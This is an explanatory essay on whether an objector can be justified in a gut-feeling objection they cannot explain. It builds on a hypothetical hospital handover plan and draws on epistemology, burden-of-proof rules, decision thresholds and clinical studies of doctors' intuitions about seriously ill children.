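# Intuition and explicit justification in judging proposals: when a gut-feeling objection can be defended

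## What is a gut-feeling objection, and what would count as defending it?

A gut-feeling objection is an objection to a proposal based on a feeling the objector cannot explain. A proposal here is any suggested action, technology or policy that somebody has to accept, reject, delay or change. People raise such objections in hospitals, courts, engineering reviews, board meetings and public arguments about new technology. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers disagree about how much weight these objections deserve.

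In a hypothetical hospital, the nurses going off shift tell the nurses coming on about each patient, face to face. A manager proposes replacing the talk with a written form. The form has a box for everything the nurses now say, it saves twenty minutes a shift, and a month's trial on one ward went smoothly. One member of the committee reviewing the plan spent twenty years on hospital wards. She reads it twice and finds no mistake, but feels uneasy. When the chair asks her what is wrong with the plan, she doesn't know, but she thinks something is.

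Her unease is an *intuition*, a judgement that comes to mind without conscious reasoning, so even she cannot inspect its grounds. The chair wants *explicit justification*, meaning stated reasons that other people can examine and challenge, and the manager has already supplied plenty of it. Her unease may also draw on *common sense*, the beliefs and habits of judgement that a community shares and relies on without having argued for them. Most people would agree, for instance, that colleagues tell each other things they would never write down. An intuition belongs to one person, though it may just be common sense applied too fast for that person to notice.

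Scholars use the word "intuition" in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) deals with the kind that interests philosophers, such as the way it simply seems true that a square cannot have five sides, and sets aside cases like a nurse sensing that an infant has sepsis. The nurse is the better model for gut-feeling objections. Gigerenzer's *We Know More Than We Can Tell* (2023) comes closer to that case by defining an intuition as a feeling that rests on long experience, appears quickly and has an unconscious rationale. But under this definition a beginner could have no intuitions at all, and anyone who did have one would already have part of a defense for it. It seems better to leave experience out of the definition and ask separately whether the person objecting has it.

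A person can also keep having a feeling of this kind after they stop believing it, just as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them. Greve (2018), in *Skill and Scepticism*, therefore separates an intuitive appearance, which is how something strikes a person, from an intuitive judgement, which the person may or may not base on that appearance. The reviewer could put her unease down to old habit and vote for the form. She would still feel uneasy, but she would not be objecting, because her objection begins only when she trusts the feeling.

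### Emotion, prejudice and the argument kept back

An intuition differs from an emotion in what could make it wrong, not in being calmer. Lerner (2006), in *Reasonable Suspicion and Mere Hunches*, a law professor's defence of police intuition, describes hunches as quick, hard to put into words, and closer to emotion than to reasoning. Suppose the reviewer always enjoyed the talk at the end of a shift and is sad to see it go. If the form works well, her intuition that something is wrong with the plan is mistaken, but her sadness is not. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, draws a similar line for the engineers who write the internet's technical standards, saying that a chair should find out whether an objector merely dislikes a choice or thinks it is unacceptable. Some writers do treat an emotion as evidence, as the bioethicist Leon Kass treated repugnance at human cloning,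 but they can do so only by reading a judgement into it.

Prejudice is harder to separate from a gut-feeling objection, because it can also lead to a judgment of the plan. A prejudice is a judgment about a person or a kind of thing that someone forms before looking at the case and doesn't revise afterward. The reviewer may distrust the manager because he used to work for a consulting firm, and this distrust could feel exactly like insight. Introspection won't settle which it is, and it would help more to ask whether she would feel the same if a senior nurse had written the identical plan.

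Turning out to be right does not defend a gut-feeling objection either. Lerner recounts the story of an airline ticket agent who, on the morning of September 11, 2001, thought that one of two passengers looked like "an Arab terrorist", and then gave himself "a mental slap" for thinking it. The passengers were hijackers. But being right once did not make the agent's reported reason a good one, because it would also have picked out a great many innocent travellers.

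Some objectors know their reason but keep it to themselves. The reviewer might have heard that the trial ward covered up two mishaps, and say "I just have a feeling" to protect the friend who told her. She has an argument, but she needs a private conversation or a promise of protection to share it. Resnick describes a related case, in which a minority still thinks a proposal is deeply flawed but is too tired to keep fighting it and tells the others to do what they want. A careless chair will record this as agreement, although nobody has answered the objection. None of these remedies would help a reviewer who doesn't know what is bothering her.

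### What the objector is claiming

"Something is wrong with this" can mean that the proposal is bad, that it needs more examination, or that it must not go ahead. Objectors and the people answering them switch between these claims, which is a problem because the claims need different amounts of support.

If the reviewer says the plan is bad, they should have grounds for thinking it more likely bad than good. Saying that the committee should examine or stop the plan is a claim about what to do, so it depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as the probability that the plan is bad.

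Doctors have worked out the arithmetic, because they often have to treat people before they are sure of the diagnosis. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, set out the standard method, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. The same reasoning carries over to proposals. Let *p* be the probability that the plan is bad, *D* the harm that the committee prevents by stopping a bad plan, and *L* the benefit that it loses by stopping a good one. Stopping the plan is worthwhile when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is to say when

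*p* > *L* / (*L* + *D*).

If letting a bad plan through does as much damage as losing a good one, the committee should stop the plan once it is more likely bad than good. If letting a bad plan through does nine times as much damage, a 10 per cent chance that the plan is bad is enough to stop it.

Examining a plan more closely usually requires a lower *p* than rejecting it. Suppose again that the two mistakes are equally serious, and that a closer look takes almost no time or money, catches nine bad plans in ten and wrongly condemns one good plan in ten. The look is then worthwhile whenever *p* is between 10 and 90 per cent. Below 10 per cent, the plan would still be more likely good than bad after an unfavourable finding, so the committee would approve it anyway. Above 90 per cent, the committee would reject the plan even after a favourable finding. If the examination is slow or expensive,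 this range is narrower.

The gap between the probability that justifies testing and the probability that justifies treatment can be very wide. de Rooij and colleagues report thresholds that researchers derived from clinicians' choices in hypothetical cases of possible tuberculosis in patients with HIV. For a hospital patient in stable condition, testing made sense once the probability of tuberculosis reached about 8 per cent, but treating without a test made sense only at 97 per cent or above. For an unstable patient, the thresholds fell to 0.08 per cent and 23 per cent because delay could be fatal.

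So the reviewer can think the form is probably fine and still ask for another look at it without contradicting herself. She can even want it stopped, if the harm would be grave and the hospital would lose little by keeping the old handover. A demand to stop a plan usually needs the most support, because stopping it gives up whatever good the plan would have done.

This arithmetic requires a value for *p*, which nobody gives the reviewer. Sensing trouble is also a separate skill from knowing how sure one must be before acting. When researchers asked clinicians how probable tuberculosis had to be before they would treat it, the answers ranged from 20 to 50 per cent, while the calculated thresholds were around 2 or 3 per cent. The doctors may have been weighing something the formula leaves out, such as the regret of having harmed a healthy patient, or they may simply have been wrong.

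General practitioners seem to accept a gut feeling more readily as a reason to examine further than as a reason to act. In *Consensus on gut feelings in general practice* (2009), Stolper, Van Royen and colleagues asked 27 Dutch and Belgian experts to agree on what a doctor's "sense of alarm" is. The panel defined it as an uneasy feeling that something is wrong, without specific indications, which prompts the doctor to look for a serious cause. By the second round of voting, 73 per cent accepted that the feeling starts a search. Support for the statement that it also calls for some step to prevent serious harm stayed at 58 per cent, below the 70 per cent needed for consensus, until a last round in which most of the panel met in small groups. The study established what doctors mean by the feeling but not how often it is right. Objectors sometimes need the stronger claim that a hunch is a reason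 to act, as did the engineers who argued against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

### Who has to make the case

How much the reviewer must show also depends on who bears the *burden of proof*, the duty to make the case or lose the argument. Its counterpart is a *presumption*, the position that stands unless someone makes a good enough case against it. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, trace the usual account to Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop. He insisted that a presumption in favor of a view puts the burden of proof on its opponents, without implying that the view is probably true.

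Whately thought there was a presumption in favour of every existing institution, and another against anything contrary to prevailing opinion, which comes close to a presumption in favour of common sense. On this view the reviewer does not have to prove anything, and the spoken handover stays until the manager has made a sufficient case. But Whately also accepted that one presumption could rebut another. He argued that every restriction is an evil in itself, so those who want to keep one must show that it is necessary. The manager could likewise reply that twenty minutes of compulsory talk is a restriction on busy nurses.

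The philosopher Alfred Sidgwick objected in 1884 that ordinary argument has no authority to lay down such rules, so asking someone for proof is asking a favour. That is a fair point about conversation, but committees do have rules, and some require objectors to give reasons. Under the directives of ISO/IEC (2026), two bodies that publish international technical standards, a national member that votes against starting work on a new standard must attach a statement justifying its vote, or the vote does not count. The secretariat may not judge the quality of the justification, and members that vote yes need not give one. Approval takes two thirds of the votes, so a proposal with nineteen votes for and eleven against fails. If two of the eleven objectors give no justification, their votes are dropped, and the proposal reaches two thirds with nineteen votes out of twenty-eight.

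### Two ways to defend the objection

The reviewer might defend her objection by giving the reasons behind her feeling. Suppose she realises a week later that in a spoken handover the nurse coming on asks questions, that some of what matters most comes out only in the answers, and that nobody can question a form. She now has an argument that the committee can test by counting how often a question at handover changes a patient's care, and that the manager can address, perhaps by adding a short phone call. Greve takes an epigraph from Sherlock Holmes, who says of recognising a retired sergeant of Marines, "It was easier to know it than to explain why I know it," but then explains how he knew.

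A reason found afterwards may not be what produced the feeling. The head of a large consulting firm told Gigerenzer anonymously that more than half of its client contacts involved justifying decisions the client had already made. Whether the reason produced the feeling matters less to the committee than one might expect, since a good reason against the form is good wherever it came from, but it matters a good deal for the reviewer's reputation as a judge.

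If she left the feeling unexplained, she would have to rely on that reputation to show that she is a reliable judge of such matters. Suppose she had the same unease about twenty earlier plans and twelve of them failed, while only one in ten failed among the plans she was happy with. Her unease would then be evidence, even if no one could explain it. The comparison is essential because twelve failures in twenty would not be evidence in a hospital where 60 per cent of all plans fail. The record also has to concern the right subject. Gigerenzer points out that a tennis professional's excellent intuitions about the forehand do not extend to investing. Similarly, twenty years on the wards may teach someone a lot about handovers but very little about software contracts.

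Few objectors have a record like that, so colleagues usually have to rely on the objector's experience and standing. Whately allowed a presumption in favour of experts, but thought it was often matched by their bias towards whatever makes them look superior to outsiders. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks which experts a person should trust, and the committee members who have never worked on a ward face that question about the reviewer. Even a good record also has a practical drawback that her argument about questions does not. It may justify a delay, but it doesn't identify anything for the manager to fix, and the manager can rebut it only by challenging the reviewer herself.

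American law had to choose between these two kinds of defence when it set the rules for police stops in the street. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) the Supreme Court required an officer to point to "specific and articulable facts" and ruled out "inarticulate hunches". The argument for the rule, according to FindLaw, is that officers who act on hunches may be acting on prejudice. Lerner replies that the rule changes what officers say in court far more than what they do on the street. At a hearing months later, an officer can easily claim to have seen a bulge in a jacket or a furtive gesture, so the rule mainly hurts officers who are honest or inarticulate. Lerner would pay more attention to how often an officer's stops find criminals and how respectfully the officer treats people. The hospital committee, like anyone else who must judge a proposal, faces the same difficulty. Counting only stated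 reasons may let fluent bad arguments defeat sound objections that people can't put into words, but counting unstated reasons as well may let in prejudice.

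## Can a person be justified in an objection they cannot explain?

The reviewer who could not tell the chair what was wrong with the handover form had shown no grounds for her objection, but she may still have had some. The American philosopher William Alston thought this difference basic. His *Concepts of Epistemic Justification* (1985) distinguishes being justified in a belief, which is a condition a person is in, from justifying the belief, which is the act of showing that it is true or well founded. Someone who sees milk on the table is justified in believing it is there, even if she has never argued for it. People have never argued for most of what they know by looking and listening, so a theory that made knowledge depend on arguing would imply that they know almost none of it.

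Alston (1988), in *An Internalist Externalism*, held that a belief is justified when it rests on an adequate ground, meaning an experience or another belief that makes it very likely to be true. Only the features that guided the belief count as part of its ground. Suppose two people get exactly the same view of a dog and both conclude that it is a collie. One is responding to distinctively collie features, while the other would call any fairly large dog a collie. Only the first person is justified, although both might give the same answer if asked.

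### Recognising a face or a forgery

This account does not require people to name the features that guide them. Alston's example is recognising an acquaintance by subtle cues that he could not specify even after careful reflection. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, used the term *tacit knowledge* for knowledge that a person uses but cannot put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he pointed out that people can pick a familiar face out of an enormous crowd but usually cannot say how they do it. He also noted that a witness who could never have described a suspect's nose can choose the right one from a police picture kit. The kit helps her communicate some of what she knows, but she must have known it beforehand, and she still cannot say how she matches the nose she remembers to the one in the picture. So a person's failure to answer an open question such as "what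 is wrong with it?" is weak evidence that her objection has no basis.

A person's inability to explain an objection doesn't show whether she has good grounds for it. Two museum curators might look at the same painting and say that it looks like a forgery, though neither can say why. One is responding to something in the brushwork, while the other would feel the same about any picture from a dealer he dislikes. On Alston's account, only the first is justified, and the museum's director cannot tell which curator that is by listening to them.

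Alston thought that being reliably right was not enough to make a belief justified. If correct beliefs about the future of the stock market popped into someone's head, he thought, most people would hesitate to call them justified, because the person could find no basis for them. Unlike this forecaster, the reviewer can point to the plan and to how it struck her as she read it, though she cannot identify the feature of the plan that prompted her objection.

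Alston argued that people would have no use for the idea of a justified belief if they never challenged one another's beliefs. The concept grew out of that practice, and he concluded that a justified belief is one that "could survive a critical reflection." On his view, a belief can be justified even if nobody has carried out the reflection and the believer is incapable of it.

The philosopher Declan Smithies tightens this proposal in *Why Justification Matters*, arguing that a belief is justified if it would survive ideal critical reflection on the basis it actually has. Smithies then uses the proposal against Alston, who held that people need access to the experience behind a belief but not to the fact that the experience is a good sign of the truth. With only that access, the reviewer could reflect far enough to identify her unease but would have no idea whether to trust it.

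If Smithies is right, the reviewer needs some reason to trust her feeling, such as remembering earlier occasions when it proved correct. That is still much less than being able to explain what prompted the feeling. A new recruit with the same unease but no such memory would be less justified in objecting.

### The case for requiring a defence

Other philosophers think that Alston separated the condition from the activity too sharply. On a *dialectical* view of justification, a belief that its holder cannot defend when someone properly challenges it is not justified. Lammenranta (2017), in *Neo-Pyrrhonism*, sets out the argument in its general form, which ancient Greek sceptics used against every belief whatever. Applied to the reviewer, it runs as follows:

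1. If a person is justified in believing something, she can defend it against appropriate challenges.
2. The chair's question, "what is wrong with the plan?", is an appropriate challenge.
3. The reviewer cannot answer it.
4. So she is not justified in believing that something is wrong with the plan.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Lammenranta supports the first premise by arguing that people talk about knowledge because they want to pick out good informants. A listener who already believes what he hears may not ask for reasons, but one who has doubts will ask "how do you know?", and if he gets no answer he will not treat the speaker as someone who knows.

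That is a fair description of how people treat informants, but it doesn't fully support the premise. A listener who turns away an informant has decided not to rely on her, and he may have to do that even when she is right and has excellent grounds. Lammenranta mentions that one could accommodate this by saying that people need a defence for what they assert but not for what they know. The reviewer might then know that the plan is bad without being in a position to assert it, though she could still say that she is uneasy, which nobody is likely to dispute.

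In *Skepticism and Disagreement*, Lammenranta also attacks views like Alston's, using an example in which two people put their thermometers into the same bucket of water. One thermometer reads 18 degrees and the other 20. Each person trusts their own thermometer, and they have no other evidence. It seems obvious that both should stop believing their readings. Yet if justification depends only on having a reliable source, whoever happens to own the good thermometer may keep believing its reading.

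The example is good, but it concerns disagreement, not explanation. Both owners can explain their beliefs, though neither has a reason to prefer one thermometer to the other. Lammenranta accepts that a follower of the reliability view could say that learning of the rival reading cancels the justification. The reviewer and the manager are in a similar position if they have only their feelings, hers that the plan is wrong and his that it is right. Their position is different if he has results from a month's trial, or if she has worked on the wards for twenty years and he never has.

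Adam Leite defends a more demanding version of the dialectical view. In *A Localist Solution to the Regress of Epistemic Justification*, he proposes that to be justified is to be able to give objectively good reasons. These reasons must be drawn from considerations that the person believes there is no reason to doubt, and that belief must be both responsible and correct. A person who bases a belief on a reason must also believe that the reason supports the belief.

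In *Believing One's Reasons Are Good*, Leite imagines a man who says he believes his lawn has moles because it is full of holes and collapsed tunnels. When asked whether holes and tunnels are a good sign of moles, he says he has no idea. His reply is bizarre, and the reviewer would sound just as odd if she objected because she felt uneasy and then said she had no view on whether her unease meant anything.

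Leite adds a case in which a friend leaving a restaurant table tells you to finish her chocolate dessert, but the room is noisy and you don't hear her. If you eat it anyway, you behave badly even though you were entitled to eat it. Similarly, someone who acts on a feeling without responsibly believing that it is a good guide is open to criticism, even if it is an excellent guide. But a committee has to consider the patients as well as its members' conduct. If the reviewer's unease does tend to accompany bad plans, the patients are at risk no matter how irresponsible she was to trust it.

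The dialectical view also has a difficulty about time. The reviewer could not answer the chair at the meeting, but a week later she realised that nobody can ask a form questions. Kotilainen (2021), in *Begging the Question Against a Peer?*, points out that anyone who ties justification to what a person can defend has to say what "can" means, and takes it to mean being able to reply whenever an appropriate challenge comes up. On that reading, she was unjustified at the meeting and justified a week later, although she had learned nothing new about hospital wards. This is a strange account of how well founded her belief was, and makes more sense as an account of when she was entitled to insist on it.

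### Does this favour the articulate?

An obvious complaint about the dialectical view is that it favors people who are good at talking. Lammenranta quotes the philosopher Robert Audi, who compares justification to good character, which a small child can have without being able to defend it against attack. Leite accepts that very young children and most animals cannot meet his requirement, but sees no reason why they should. "Different abilities allow for different statuses," he writes, and adults can reflect on their reasons in a way that toddlers and dogs cannot.

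This answer doesn't help much with the reviewer. She is an adult who reflects well on most things, but she can't access what she has learned about handovers by reflecting. Kotilainen reports a similar point from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who asks why someone thinks their maths teacher at school was called Mrs Hanson. Most people could not produce the evidence for a belief like that, but this doesn't make the belief less justified.

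Leite's better answer is that the reasons must be objectively good. A manager who talks fluently but gives bad reasons is no more justified than a reviewer who gives none. So the view does not reward eloquence itself, though a committee applying it may well do so, because its members will sometimes mistake a confident answer for a sound one. A reviewer also needs no special gift to give a reason such as "I ran wards for twenty years, and the last three times I felt like this the plan failed." The people the requirement excludes are those who have good judgement but don't know they have it.

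Kotilainen suggests holding different beliefs to different standards. People know by introspection that they are not in pain, and nobody expects them to win a debate about it. But someone who claimed to have good reasons for a view on global taxation, yet said they forgot them whenever the subject came up, would convince nobody. A hospital's handover policy is a public matter, so by Kotilainen's standard the reviewer ought to be able to defend her view of it. Her case differs somewhat from the taxation case, though, because anyone can look up the arguments about taxation, whereas some of what she knows came from being on the ward at seven in the morning, and her colleagues have no other way of learning it.

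### When is "why?" a fair question?

If every challenge is appropriate, the dialectical argument implies that nobody is justified in believing anything. When the manager gives a reason for his plan, the reviewer can ask for a reason for that reason, and so on. The manager will either argue in a circle, run out of answers or have to keep giving reasons forever. Wieland (2013), in *Is Justification Dialectical?*, agrees with the sceptics that justification is dialectical, but only under certain conditions.

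The philosophers Robert Brandom and Michael Williams accept that justification involves answering challenges, but they limit which challenges need an answer. Williams thinks the trouble starts with a view he calls prior grounding. On this view, as Cintora (2011) describes it, people must earn their justification by responsible conduct, hold a belief only on adequate grounds, and themselves possess evidence that makes the belief very likely to be true. A gut-feeling objection fails this test if the objector must be able to state the evidence.

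Williams and Brandom propose a *default-and-challenge* model instead. On this model, a person is entitled to a claim by default until somebody gives a reason to doubt it. Merely asking "why?" does not count as a reason, since anyone can ask it about any claim. The everyday certainties that G. E. Moore defended as common sense are the natural examples of claims with a secure default entitlement.

Ordinary conversation only partly fits this model. In *Justification, Justifying, and Leite’s Localism*, Perrine observes that it would be bizarre to demand a justification from someone who remembers having hash browns for breakfast. But it is proper to ask someone who predicts the winner of the next election "why do you think so?", even without any reason to think them wrong.

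Perrine also discusses Leite's example of a woman who tells her spouse that her sister is unhappy at work. The spouse asks why she thinks so, and she says she has just heard it from their mother on the phone. It would be ridiculous for the spouse to then ask why she thinks it was her mother. Leite thinks this is because a bare "why?" is out of place once a speaker responsibly and correctly believes there is no reason to doubt what she says. Perrine replies that, on the natural reading, there was no reason to doubt the remark about the sister either, yet it was fine to ask why she believed it.

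Perhaps what matters is whether the listener can see how the speaker would know. Anyone can see how a woman would recognise her mother's voice, but not how she would have found out about her sister's job from inside a study. If so, the chair may fairly ask the reviewer "why?", because it isn't obvious how anyone could tell from two readings of the plan that the form is bad. She can answer by describing her experience, without explaining the feeling.

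With a new proposal, both sides can claim the default, the manager for his plan and the reviewer for the spoken handover. Whately's presumption in favour of existing institutions would favour the reviewer, but default-and-challenge does not, because it concerns entitlement to claims and a proposal is a request to do something. The claims on which the proposal depends are more useful to examine. The manager is predicting that a form which worked on one ward for a month will work on every ward for years. That is closer to predicting an election than to remembering breakfast, so the committee may ask him to support it without first giving a reason to doubt it. Claims about the old handover need less support, at least where they concern how it has actually gone.

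The manager has something to say because he ran a trial. Once he has described it, a colleague who only keeps asking "but why?" is no longer contributing. The reviewer's unease may be different. Leite counts as a reason to doubt any consideration whose truth counts against a belief or how someone arrived at it, even if nobody is aware of that consideration. Her unease is such a reason if it is a good guide to bad plans, even if nobody in the room knows her record. Otherwise, she has added nothing to the bare question. No theory of justification can settle whether her unease is a good guide.

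### How things seem

Michael Huemer, another American philosopher, would say the reviewer has some justification even before the answer is known. Mizrahi's *Your Appeals to Intuition Have No Power Here!* quotes Huemer's principle of phenomenal conservatism. Under this principle, if something seems true to a person, that person has at least some justification for believing it in the absence of defeaters.

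A *defeater* is information that removes or weakens the support for a belief. Aikin (2018), in *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal*, explains the two main kinds with the example of a witness's testimony. Learning that the witness had a motive to lie undercuts the testimony, so the listener no longer has grounds to believe it, though it might still be true. An undoctored video showing something else happening rebuts the testimony. In the hospital example, learning that the reviewer has disliked every new form for twenty years would undercut her unease. A large trial in which patients did just as well with the form would rebut it.

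Huemer's principle is less demanding than Smithies's view, since she needs no positive reason to trust the feeling as long as she has no reason to distrust it. Even the new recruit would have some justification under this principle, but "at least some" may be very little. It might support another look at a plan whose failure would be grave, but it would rarely be enough to stop one.

Critics object that the principle could justify any prejudice. If it seems to a committee member that nurses trained abroad are careless, and he has never asked himself why, the principle appears to give him some justification for believing it. Huemer replies to such objections that justification concerns what it is reasonable to believe from the person's own point of view. It would be unreasonable for someone to reject an impression he has no reason to doubt, but once he has reason to suspect that it comes from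 bias, he has a defeater and loses his justification.

The reply is consistent, but it implies that a bigot who has never reflected on his prejudice has a little justification for it, and many philosophers will find that too much. How much this matters in practice depends on how easily people acquire defeaters, or reasons to distrust their intuitions. Most adults have heard that first impressions of foreigners are often unfair, which gives them a reason to distrust their own. They have had less chance to learn which of their feelings about paperwork are unfair.

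Mizrahi also cites a rule of thumb described by the philosopher Kent Bach, in which people infer that something is true when it seems true and no reason to the contrary *occurs* to them. This is plausible as a description of everyday thinking, but adopting it as a policy would let people trust an intuition without looking hard for reasons against it, and in a committee someone else may well think of such a reason.

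### Acting on a feeling one does not share

Even if Huemer is right and the reviewer has some justification for thinking the plan bad, that justification does not automatically pass to the rest of the committee. The plan doesn't seem wrong to them, and they have only her report that it seems wrong to her. Kotilainen quotes Michael Bergmann's remark that reporting an apparent insight to someone "is not the same as giving" it to them. Mizrahi similarly argues that philosophers cannot rationally persuade one another by appealing to intuitions, because intuitions are not public evidence.

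A reviewer's colleagues cannot share her intuition, but once she tells them about it they can judge how much weight to give it, perhaps better than she can. A chair who has kept the minutes for ten years may know that plans she disliked usually went badly, even if she has forgotten most of them. Or he may know that she objects to everything this manager suggests. So an objection can be justified for the reviewer but not for the committee, and the committee can also have good grounds for trusting her feeling when she has none herself.

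If the committee does act on her unease, it can also state a reason for doing so: "An experienced nurse is uneasy, and her unease has usually meant trouble." That is explicit justification, even though nobody has explained the unease itself. Aikin distinguishes an argument that is good in itself from one that its hearers can recognise as good, and a group that decides together needs the second kind. The reviewer cannot give such an argument about handovers, but the chair may be able to give one about the reviewer's reliability.

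Lammenranta notes that people who cannot give reasons when properly challenged are ready to take back their claim to know. If a reviewer, say an experienced nurse, does this at a meeting out of embarrassment or good manners, the others lose the evidence her unease gave them. They then vote as though she had read the plan twice and had no misgivings.

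## When does an unexplained feeling carry information?

Whether the reviewer's unease is a good guide to bad plans is a question of fact, and psychologists have studied similar questions for decades. For a long time they seemed to reach opposite answers. Gary Klein came to admire expert intuition after studying fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their heads and acted on it. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition led people astray. The two worked together for several years to find out where they differed, and in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they reported that they agreed on most points.

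Both accept Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is just recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something the expert has stored in memory, and that memory supplies the answer. A nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill is doing much the same thing as a person who notices that a friend looks tired.

If that is right, an intuition can be skilled only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that predict the outcome. The person must also have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues, even if she can't name them.

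Fires and sick babies meet the first condition fairly well, since a building that is about to collapse usually gives some sign of it. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could pick out babies with dangerous infections before blood tests turned positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found that the feeling was based on real signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Share prices are different, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, traders would already have bid up the price. Long-range political events seem just as hard to predict. Philip Tetlock followed experts' predictions for some fifteen years and found that they were no more accurate than those of ordinary newspaper readers.

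People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician in the early twentieth century who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

The strength of a feeling is a poor guide to whether it meets these conditions. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and after each interview he felt sure he knew how the candidate would perform. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were close to worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. People tend to be confident when their information is coherent, even if it is sparse and unreliable. So the committee learns little about a plan when the reviewer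 says she has never felt so strongly about one.

### Formulas against experts

Much of Kahneman's suspicion of experts goes back to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as who would do well at college and who would turn violent. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

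Later reviewers have mostly confirmed this, though they also found that experts often do about as well as the formula. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found the formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count of the same studies, the formula did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65.

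Part of the reason is that experts are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a formula that gave the test's eleven scales the same weights the clinician did. When he tried the formulas on new patients, they were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied. The formulas added no knowledge, but they applied each clinician's policy the same way every time, while the clinician might judge the same file differently on different days. The hospital reviewer may be inconsistent too. The committee could easily ask her again in a week, or have two other experienced nurses read the plan without telling them what she thought.

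Kahneman and Klein do not conclude from these contests that experts are inept, because the tasks mostly involved weak and noisy cues and the formulas were often wrong too. People generally find a strong, simple cue if they get enough practice and accurate feedback, and nobody in this line of research has found clinicians missing a very good cue that a formula used.

A formula also works only under certain conditions. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that Meehl's problems have a small set of possible outcomes and data that a machine can read. Kahneman and Klein add that there must be a body of similar cases, a reliable measure of success, and little risk that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. Parole fits well, because a prisoner either reoffends or does not, and the authorities have thousands of old files. The handover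 form doesn't fit at all. Nobody has a formula for predicting whether a ward will miss its evening conversation, so Meehl's finding gives the manager no grounds for overruling the reviewer. But the lack of a formula isn't evidence that the reviewer is skilled at predicting this either.

A formula can also take an expert's gut feeling as an input and fix in advance what follows from it. Van den Bruel and Thompson, two doctors who study childhood infections, describe a rule that clears a sick child of serious infection if she is not short of breath, has a temperature no higher than 39.5°C, does not have diarrhoea between the ages of one and two and a half, and gives the doctor no gut feeling that something is wrong. The rule catches 97 per cent of serious infections and correctly clears 87 per cent of the other children.

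### Doctors and sick children

Medicine has better evidence about gut feelings than most fields because researchers can get doctors to record the feeling before the outcome is known. In *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (2012), Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues analysed records of 3,890 children who saw a general practitioner or community paediatrician in Flanders about a sudden illness. At the end of each consultation, the doctor noted whether the child seemed seriously ill on the usual clinical grounds and, separately, whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if the reason was unclear.

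Doctors judged on the usual grounds that 3,369 of the children had a mild illness, but six of those children later went into hospital with a serious infection. Acting on the doctors' gut feelings could have caught two of the six cases, but it would also have raised false alarms about 44 children who turned out to have nothing serious.

Doctors measure how informative a sign is by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often the sign appears when a condition is present than when it is absent. Here the feeling appeared in 33 per cent of the children with a serious infection and in 1.3 per cent of the others, which gives a ratio of 25.5. That is high for any medical sign, but it is based on six children with a serious infection. If the doctors had felt uneasy about one of them instead of two, the ratio would have been about half as large. The reported 95 per cent confidence interval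 runs from 7.9 to 82.

Whether twenty-two false alarms for each true one is acceptable depends on what doctors do when they feel alarmed. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague and careful instructions to the parents about what to watch for. They warn that sending every such child to hospital because an inexperienced doctor feels uneasy could fill emergency departments unnecessarily. A doctor's lack of alarm isn't reassuring either, since the doctors felt none about four of the six seriously ill children.

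Senior doctors reported gut feelings less often than junior ones, and their feelings were no more accurate, which fits badly with the idea that practice improves intuition. Van den Bruel and colleagues suspect that experienced doctors consciously notice cues they once only sensed, and so have fewer unexplained feelings. A simpler explanation may be that doctors get too little feedback. Only about one child in two hundred in this study had a serious infection, so a doctor has few chances to learn what one looks like.

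The evidence from hospitals is less favourable to gut feeling. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019) reports on 162 children with fever in the emergency department of a children's hospital in Riga, of whom 46 (28 per cent) had a serious bacterial infection. Doctors had a gut feeling about half of those 46 and about 16.4 per cent of the other children, so the feeling was about three times as common when there was a serious infection (a likelihood ratio of 3.1). The ratio was higher for certified paediatricians (4.9) than for trainees (2.4), but the confidence intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the difference.

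Urbane and colleagues confusingly conclude that gut feeling was "not significantly predictive" of serious infection. Their own figures show a clear association, with a p-value below 0.001 and a confidence interval for the ratio of 1.9 to 5.1, where 1 would mean the feeling carried no information. They also write that the feeling was significantly more common in the infected children. They seem to mean that it was too weak to settle a diagnosis by itself, which is true.

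A more serious doubt is whether these feelings were really unexplained, since most of the doctors whose gut feeling was right could have given a reason if asked. In 21 of those 23 cases, the doctor had also ticked a recognised warning sign, such as drowsiness or fast breathing.

*What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which family doctors and nurses across England assessed 8,394 children with coughs and other signs of a chest or throat infection. The clinicians reported a gut feeling that something was wrong in about a fifth of the children. Of those children, 1.8 per cent went into hospital within 30 days, against 0.7 per cent of the rest, and their odds of admission were 2.47 times as high. Once the researchers took account of explicit signs, such as wheezing and skin that sucks in between the ribs with each breath, the odds ratio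 fell to 1.11, which is indistinguishable from no link.

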